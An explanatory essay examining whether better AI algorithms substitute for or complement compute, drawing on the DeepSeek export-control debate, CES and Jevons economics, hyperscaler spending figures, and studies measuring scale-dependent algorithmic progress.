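# Algorithmic know-how and compute at the AI frontier: complements or substitutes?

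## What are compute and algorithmic know-how, and why weigh one against the other?

Compute is the calculation that chips perform to train or run an AI model. Algorithmic know-how is the methods, recipes and engineering skill that make a model more capable for a given amount of compute. A developer needs some of both to reach the frontier, which is the highest capability that anyone has achieved at a given time. It is less clear whether better methods let a developer need fewer chips or make each chip more useful, so that the developers with the most chips gain the most. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the value of that policy depends partly on which possibility is closer to the truth.

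### Training, clusters and inference

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of small processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's weights. During a training run, the network processes examples, and whenever it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

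In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and shifts towards whatever scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

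Engineers measure all this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (roughly, each weight) for every token (a word or a piece of one). About 2 of these go to making the network's prediction and 4 to working out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. A well-run Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 475 years. Ten thousand chips would need 17 days if they could share the work perfectly.

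That is why developers build clusters, which are large numbers of chips wired together to work on one calculation at the same time. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest data centers and measures them in H100 equivalents. The record rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to about 760,000 in late May 2026, doubling every seven months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The original run took 90 to 100 days. A company's total stock of chips can exceed that of any single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's stock at 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023.

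Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and it uses chips every time someone queries the model. More compute can improve performance here as well as in training, because a model that can work longer on a problem often does better at it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use on a task changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

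### What more compute buys

Researchers score a pretrained model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss follows a power law as the model, the dataset and the compute grow. Over the range where the law holds, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A developer can use them to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, and Kaplan notes that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

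Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example that uses tasks instead of loss in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem every developer faces, that each further step costs ten times as much as the last. Developers have kept paying for larger training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

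The other way up the curve is to find a method that gets more out of the same FLOP.

### Kinds of know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study of how to protect such insights from theft, defines them broadly as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes model weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. Excluding public knowledge makes sense for a study of secrets but less sense here, since a published method saves as much compute as a secret one.

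The methods fall into roughly six kinds, though the borders are loose.

Architecture is the plan of the network. The best-known example is the transformer, published in 2017, which relates all the words in a passage to one another at once instead of processing them in order. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the transformer improved models about as much as using seven times the training compute would have, with a margin of error from 3 to 46 times.

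The training recipe covers choices such as how big to make the model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for their compute budgets and training them on too little text. People call this the Chinchilla result, after the model that demonstrated it. Data methods include filtering junk and duplicates out of text from the web. Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining, such as asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model towards the preferred kind.

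Inference methods make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them. Cluster engineering makes thousands of chips work as one machine, for example by dividing the numbers that training has to keep in memory among the chips so that none runs out of room.

Some algorithmic know-how is easy to pass on. The Chinchilla result fits in a sentence (use a smaller model and more text), and so does the idea of speculative decoding. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 said that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete custom training pipeline is much harder to pass on. It can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and part of what makes it work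 may exist only as tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents don't fully convey. Cluster engineering is mostly hard to pass on too, and data filtering probably is as well, because deciding what counts as junk takes a lot of trial and error. Post-training is somewhere in between, since its ideas are simple but fiddly to carry out.

Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling, whose head, Ted Moskovitz, describes its work in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as figuring out "how to turn compute into smarter models". The company probably wouldn't keep a team for this if the answer were simple. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend against copying.

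### Multipliers, complements and substitutes

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a technique cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Some researchers call this a "compute-equivalent gain." With a multiplier of 2, the model in Amodei's example that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while a very large one of about 10.

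Multiply a developer's physical compute by the multipliers of the methods in use, and the result is effective compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP that uses one technique worth a factor of 2 and another worth 1.5 has

10^25 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

of effective compute, measured against the older methods. The sum assumes that the two techniques do not overlap, and that each is worth the same at every scale. The second assumption is shaky, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the compute behind them.

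This arithmetic isn't enough by itself to tell whether know-how and chips are substitutes or complements. They seem interchangeable in that a developer gets the same effective compute from ten times the chips as from a tenfold multiplier. But the same multiplier also adds more effective compute for a developer who has more chips, which suggests they are complements. A multiplier of 2 adds 10^24 FLOP for a developer who has 10^24, and a hundred times as much for one who has 10^26.

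Economists call two goods substitutes when one can replace the other, as margarine can replace butter, and complements when each makes the other more useful, as printers and ink do. One test is whether people buy more or less of one good when the other gets cheaper. They buy less butter when margarine gets cheaper, but more ink when printers do. For AI, the test is whether developers who find a better method then want fewer chips or more.

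### The dispute of January 2025

Until early 2025, this was mostly a question for specialists. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released two models, V3 and R1, within about a month. They came close to leading American models on several tasks, and V3 reportedly cost only $5.6 million to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and people began to ask whether the chip controls had failed.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that a shortage of chips had driven Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that American engineers, who had plenty of chips, felt less pressure to look for. On this argument, the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow, and once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the methods.

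Amodei drew the opposite conclusion, that controls keeping China from getting chips mattered even more than before. He argued that companies spend whatever they save through cheaper methods on training smarter models, so their spending on chips doesn't fall. The most powerful systems, in his view, would still take millions of chips.

Others soon sided with Amodei. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, answered the argument from scarcity by saying that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips should be leading the field, and they were not. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

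Neither side was entirely disinterested, since Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and Brookings disclosed unrestricted donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. More importantly, they were partly talking about different things. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had already distinguished two effects of better methods: more developers can reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and any given budget can reach a higher level (the "performance effect"). Brookings was mainly discussing the access effect, and Amodei the performance effect. Both effects can be real, in which case the disagreement is about which one matters more for what a government is trying to prevent.

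### What hangs on the answer

If know-how can substitute for chips, a rival with few chips can work around chip controls by discovering, buying or stealing better methods, and a government that wants its controls to hold will have to guard the methods too. If know-how is of little use without a large cluster, guarding it adds little to chip controls that already work. It adds more when some chips get past the controls, because each stolen method lets the rival do more with those chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make both claims within a few pages. They warn that stolen insights could offset hardware disadvantages, but also observe that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

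Restricting either input has drawbacks. Chip controls reduce American firms' sales abroad, as Brookings complained. Strong protection for ideas can change how a laboratory works by requiring isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on whom researchers may talk to or where they may travel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) favours compute as the lever where a government needs one, because control over it helps a government see who is doing what and enforce prohibitions. But it also warns that progress in hardware and software will erode many such measures over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, likewise concludes that export controls can gain time but may not achieve permanent containment.

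Some proposals already assume that algorithmic progress can't be exploited without a large cluster. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a scheme for international agreement known as Plan A held that developers could safely publish their algorithmic progress, because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. That assumption began to look less safe in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the stir this caused among researchers and policy people. backslashN worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might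 soon be dangerous, or might be already.

Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months, which many companies and governments could manage. But that figure covers only the run itself, for a developer who already has Anthropic's methods, and excludes whatever Anthropic spent on finding them.

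## Can one technique both save chips and raise the demand for them?

Yes, and the simplest model of AI development shows how. Write E for effective compute, A for the combined multiplier of a developer's methods, and C for its physical compute. Then

E = A × C

Know-how replaces chips when the goal is a single, fixed capability. If that capability takes 60 units of effective compute, a developer whose methods have a multiplier of 1 needs 60 units of chips to reach it. With a multiplier of 2 the developer needs 30, and with a multiplier of 3, 20.

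But an extra unit of chips adds 1 unit of effective compute with the old methods and 3 with the best ones. Better know-how makes each chip more productive, and more chips increase the gain from a better method.

So know-how can be both a substitute for chips, because it reduces the number needed to reach a fixed capability level, and a complement to them, because it increases how much an additional chip can do.

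### How easily one input replaces the other

Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution. It measures how far a firm shifts the ratio of its two inputs, in percent, when their relative price changes by 1%. The usual formula for working with it is the constant-elasticity (CES) form:

E = (w × A^r + (1 − w) × C^r)^(1/r)

Here w is the weight on know-how, between 0 and 1, and r sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r). Inputs are gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the same form to AI research, with compute and the work of researchers as the inputs.

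Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and A and C both start at 1, so that E is also 1. Multiplying know-how by 100 without adding chips raises E to 1.98 if the elasticity is 0.5, to 10 if it is 1, and to about 30 if it is 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of know-how would raise E past 2. At an elasticity of 2, a developer with no chips would still have an E of 25. That can't be literally true of AI, because training a model requires a computer, but an elasticity of 2 might describe some range in the middle.

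Whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and know-how is above or below one matters a great deal for chip controls. If it is below one, a shortage of chips limits a rival's progress however good its ideas are, whereas above one, good enough ideas would let the rival progress with very few chips.

E = A × C falls between complements and substitutes. With an elasticity of one and equal weights, the CES formula gives the square root of A × C, which has the same trade-off between the two inputs. Better methods can make up for any shortage of chips, but they must improve in proportion to it, so a developer with a tenth of the chips needs methods ten times as good to keep up.

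This result is partly true by definition, because a multiplier is defined so that E = A × C holds at the scale where it was measured. The assumption that the same multiplier applies to a much larger cluster is still shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that compute could limit software progress if gains grow with scale.

In the CES formula, better know-how makes an extra chip more productive at any finite elasticity, including 2. So evidence that good methods make chips more useful doesn't prove that a rival needs the chips.

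### Two developers and one technique

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and someone discovers a technique with a multiplier of 3.

| Who has the technique | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Only the leader | 300 | 10 | 30-fold |
| Both | 300 | 30 | 10-fold |
| Only the follower | 100 | 30 | about 3.3-fold |

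If both developers have the technique, the gap between them is the same as if neither had it. But by sharing it, the leader gives up the 30-fold lead it could have had by keeping it secret, and the follower reaches 30 units, which would otherwise have taken three times as many chips. If 30 units is enough to train a model that helps people build a weapon, two developers can now train one.

The technique triples each developer's effective compute, adding 200 units for the leader and 20 for the follower. On Amodei's invented curve, where each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points on a set of coding tasks, tripling effective compute adds about 9.5 points for each developer. The leader therefore stays 20 points ahead, although it gains ten times as much effective compute as the follower.

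The follower's arrival at 30 units is the access effect, and each developer's gain from the chips it already has is the performance effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, shows both on a graph of performance against spending. A better method moves the whole curve. The access effect is how far it moves left, and the performance effect is how far it moves up. Better methods and hardware together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

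As this repeats over several years, the developer that spends most reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the biggest spender has moved on to something better. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that big spenders will therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first, but that those capabilities will still spread.

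Leading developers stay ahead only while there is room for performance to improve. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute than its rivals has almost nothing left to gain at that task. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and followers catch up. In algorithmic trading and similar contests, however, even a very small lead can be worth a lot.

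For a government worried about misuse, a dangerous capability can look like a task with a ceiling. Once a follower can do the damage, the size of the leader's lead may not matter unless the leader can use its better models for defence. That may work for software, where defenders could use a stronger model to find holes before attackers exploit them with a weaker one, but it may not work in biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

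Some techniques have much more of one effect than the other. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* describes distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as mostly widening access. It helps followers copy what exists but does little to push the frontier. By contrast, the essay predicts that the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3, such as a leaner attention mechanism, will keep improving performance at scales larger than anyone had tried, so a leader has strong reason to adopt them.

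### Where the savings go

The table holds each developer's chips fixed, but a developer that finds a better method also has to decide how many chips to buy next. Amodei's argument in January 2025 was about that decision.

If the multipliers Amodei describes compound, four small ones of 1.2 roughly equal a medium one of 2, and about thirteen equal a large one of 10. In that case, even a year without a breakthrough could easily halve the cost of training a given model. Amodei expects companies to respond by spending more on training, not less, because a smarter model is worth so much. He writes that it is a mistake to reason "as if AI is a single thing of constant quality". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price to customers, but he still expected American and Chinese laboratories to move to training runs costing billions.

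The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) illustrates the same idea with cars. If Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

Making cars ten times as fuel-efficient would benefit the owners of oil only if people responded by driving more than ten times as far. If people kept making the same trips, they would need a tenth of the fuel, and the owners would be worse off. The analogy works only if we assume that demand rises this much, which is what it is supposed to show.

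Amodei's argument has a similar gap, which his own curve shows. Suppose a developer finds a multiplier of 2. It now gets about 6 more points at every budget, but going from $10 million to $100 million still costs $90 million and still adds 20 points. If every point is worth the same amount, the developer has as much reason to take that step as it had before, so it will spend what it had planned to and end up with a better model.

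So spending will rise only if the later points of capability are worth more than the earlier ones. Amodei evidently thinks they are, since he compares another factor of ten to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. This is plausible, because a model that can finish a job by itself saves an employer a whole salary, while with a model that can do half of it, the employer still needs someone to do the other half.

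Amodei says that financial resources are the only limit on this spending. A company already at that limit can't respond to a better method by spending more, but the better model that the method produces might persuade investors to provide more money. Epoch AI suggests that algorithmic improvements may give laboratories the breakthroughs they need for their next round of funding.

### When savings would mean fewer chips

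This is an example of the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use, cancelling some of the saving. When the extra use outweighs the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the paradox after DeepSeek's releases.

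Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people increase their use when the price falls by 1%. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution.) Take the technique with a multiplier of 3, and suppose that chip prices stay where they are and that developers pass the whole saving on. Effective compute now costs a third of what it did. If the price elasticity is constant at 1.2, people want so much more of it that they need 25% more chips in total. If it is 1, they need the same number as before, and if it is 0.5 they need 42% fewer. Under these assumptions the number of chips changes by a factor of

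multiplier^(elasticity − 1)

which means that everything turns on which side of one the elasticity falls.

Estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites two for rented cloud computing, 1.2 from 2013 and a more recent one of about 0.5, but notes that neither measures demand for computation in general. For language models, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run elasticities just above one and see limited scope for a Jevons effect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, although total token use soared for some very cheap models. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for AI inference will be elastic because lower prices open up new uses,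 but does not measure it.

On their own, these numbers give little support for a strong Jevons effect, but they are a poor test of Amodei's argument. They mostly record how customers respond in the short run to the prices of existing models, while his argument is about developers who use the savings to build a new one. His argument depends on customers being willing to pay more for a better model, and the OpenRouter study found that many will pay much more. Customers can also change how they use a model once it gets cheap. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) splits the response to lower prices into growth in the market and growth in compute per use, and treats the second as critical.

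Epoch AI agrees with Amodei's conclusion but is wary of the coal analogy. Most studies of modern energy use find rebounds too small to cancel the savings. More efficient use of water has often led to higher consumption, whereas better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money. Epoch AI thinks the outcome depends on how well AI can replace other things people pay for, above all human labour. If it replaces them well, cheaper AI will take over more of their work, and total spending on AI will rise. The terms get confusing here, because better methods would raise the demand for chips if AI is a good substitute for labour.

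Conventional computing shows how this can stop. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% by the time of the essay. Epoch AI's explanation is that people had enough computing; someone with a good phone, for example, doesn't get much from a second one.

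AI could go the same way. If nearly everyone already had a good enough chatbot and nothing better was coming, a method that halved the compute needed to run it would mostly just halve the compute used. The same would happen if scaling stopped working, so that a model ten times bigger was no longer noticeably better. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that models that reason at length have no natural saturation point, because more compute keeps improving their answers. Even if that is right, demand for compute will keep growing only if people want the better answers enough to pay for them.

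A company may also keep the savings as profit. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse service takes a great deal of compute to run, but that it expects to make the service more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes this statement and reports that Meta is spending a record amount on data centers and other equipment. Meta evidently sees no conflict between profiting from one service and buying more chips overall.

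### What companies have spent since DeepSeek

Demand for chips has so far kept growing, despite predictions that DeepSeek's methods would reduce it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud and technology companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. In autumn 2025, Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* reported that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had together spent 89% more in a quarter than a year earlier. A year later, by Fitzgerald's count, those three and Amazon spent over $210 billion in a single quarter, up another 84%. Chip sales also rose, with NVIDIA reporting in November 2026 that its quarterly data center revenue had more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion.

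Microsoft made the one cut in these plans, lowering its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. That does not look like a saving from better methods, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). At Amazon, large customers' spending on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, rose nearly sevenfold in a year, while the tokens Bedrock processed rose nearly 17-fold (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). The two figures may not cover the same customers, but they suggest that the price of a token fell and that people spent more anyway.

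This rules out the claim that better methods always reduce spending on chips, but it doesn't establish that better methods caused the increase. Spending was already rising steeply before DeepSeek's releases, and no one can observe how many chips companies would have bought if their methods had not improved. The totals also include buildings, ordinary cloud computing and the chips that serve users, whereas Amodei was writing about training. A company might have bought chips because it believed bigger models would be profitable, even if its methods had not improved. Still, both explanations depend on capability remaining valuable and scaling continuing to work, and the people spending the money clearly thought both conditions would hold.

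It is less clear how long the companies can sustain this spending. The four that Fitzgerald tracks had $62 billion of free cash flow over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after it reported results. In the forecasts Vanguard shows, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays near that level until 2030. If companies can't spend more than that, a better method will no longer raise spending, but it will still let them get more out of each chip.

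A developer under effective chip controls is already in that position, for a different reason. It can't respond to a better method by ordering more chips, so the whole gain goes into what its existing chips can do. If capability is as valuable as Amodei thinks, the same method also raises the price the developer would pay a smuggler for another chip.

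## How much compute have better algorithms saved, and at what scale?

Researchers who compare published models mostly find that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance several-fold each year. Experiments since 2025 suggest that much of this saving comes from a few methods that work better the more compute a developer uses. If so, a rival with few chips gains less from knowing those methods than a leader does.

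### The eight-month halving

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT. They collected test results for over 400 language models, mostly from other people's papers, and kept the 231 or so whose size, training data and date they knew. These models date from 2012 to 2023, and the tests measure how well they predict text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank.

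The team then fitted a scaling law with time in it. Slightly simplified, it is

loss = a / (N × g^t)^α + b / (D × h^t)^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The factors g and h stand for better methods: a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so methods save a factor of g × h a year. Of about 90 versions of this formula, the one the team preferred has the compute needed for a given loss halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

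Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a saving of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better algorithms did. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure. They did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warned that the extrapolation ignores how the value of a technique can change with scale.

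The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year, which is false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimate, because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some gains that came from the methods, and the estimate of progress is too low. If developers with good methods need less data and so use less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

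One clue about which case applies is that β, which measures how fast loss falls as data grows, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. A fit in which data hardly helps has to attribute the improvement to the passage of time instead. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that this inflates the rate of progress about ninefold, so correcting for it would lengthen the eight-month estimate to more than six years. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the original paper attributes the difference to the scale of its models. But Ho, reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

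### Training the old models again

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher can train an old design and a new one on the same data and count the FLOP. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025.

They began with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. A better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a sensible range reduced it by a factor of 1.87, the modern rule for adjusting weights by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changing the schedule that sets how fast the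 model learns changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work even worse there than it did in a Model T, because nothing around it fits, so the swap would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. Multiplying together a laboratory's list of small improvements may overstate their combined saving in the same way.

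Adding generous allowances from other studies for better data, better tokenization and one more architecture change brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### A multiplier that grows

To find the rest, the team trained models of different sizes, comparing transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a passage one word at a time. A model's loss can't fall below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above that floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it, which takes a larger training run.

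No single number can describe a gap like that, so they replaced the compute multiplier with a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). For a scale-independent method, f(C) is the same at every C. For the transformer it rises. The fitted curves for loss above the floor are

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

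and setting them equal makes f(C) grow roughly as C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

Ten times as much compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's loss above the floor, but about 19% of a transformer's. A method that saved the same proportion of compute at every scale would have left that percentage unchanged. With the transformer's larger exponent, a developer gains more from each further multiplication of its chips, so the transformer was a complement to compute in a stronger sense than E = A × C allows.

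Most of the later refinements had little effect on the exponent, which fell only from 0.093 to 0.089 when the team undid four of them together.

The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla result. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute (C) on a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. Chinchilla corrected this by having the two grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saving from published formulas, without training any models. It is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7-fold at 10^23. These figures assume that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

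At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2023, moving from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction cut it 3.7-fold, and everything else cut it about 2.6-fold, for a combined saving of roughly 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress might have cut compute needs only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware.

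The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose developers stop inventing things in 2018 and just train bigger transformers every year. Their methods seem to keep improving relative to an LSTM, because f(C) keeps rising, but don't improve at all relative to the first transformer. In one such comparison in the paper, the same series of models improves by 63% a year or not at all, depending on the baseline. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of this kind. Setting aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold since 2018.

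### Five orders of magnitude

The main weakness is that the experiments were far smaller than the training runs the conclusion covers. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so a claim about 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. An algorithm's gain might depend on scale in one range of compute but not in another.

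Over that distance, small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves stay fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total saving ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper estimated a saving of more than 20,000-fold, but at a larger amount of compute. Little has also been published on how to scale an LSTM well, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

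The 3,360 figure is therefore close to a guess. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes contributed most of the gain is more reliable, because it held in every variation the team tried. The 29-fold gap, unlike the 352-fold one, comes from within or very near the range they tested.

One of their assumptions probably makes scale look less important than it is. They assumed that mixture of experts, a design that divides parts of the network into many specialised blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, saves a constant 2-fold in compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) objects that newer studies find a larger gain that grows with compute. One of these, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), predicts a saving of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. Theory is less clear. *Generalization and Scaling Laws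 for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for ordinary networks if only the parameters in use are counted, and identifies conditions under which more experts mainly shift the constants. If the gain does grow, the scale-dependent share is higher than 88%.

### Which methods need scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already sorted well-known methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly when a lot of compute is used, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They estimated each method's multiplier from earlier papers, then tested five of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A multiplier below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

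| Method | Class | Estimate from earlier papers | Measured at 50 million | Measured at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each word attends to only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory in inference) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
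| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's numbers in range) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves data within the chip more efficiently) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

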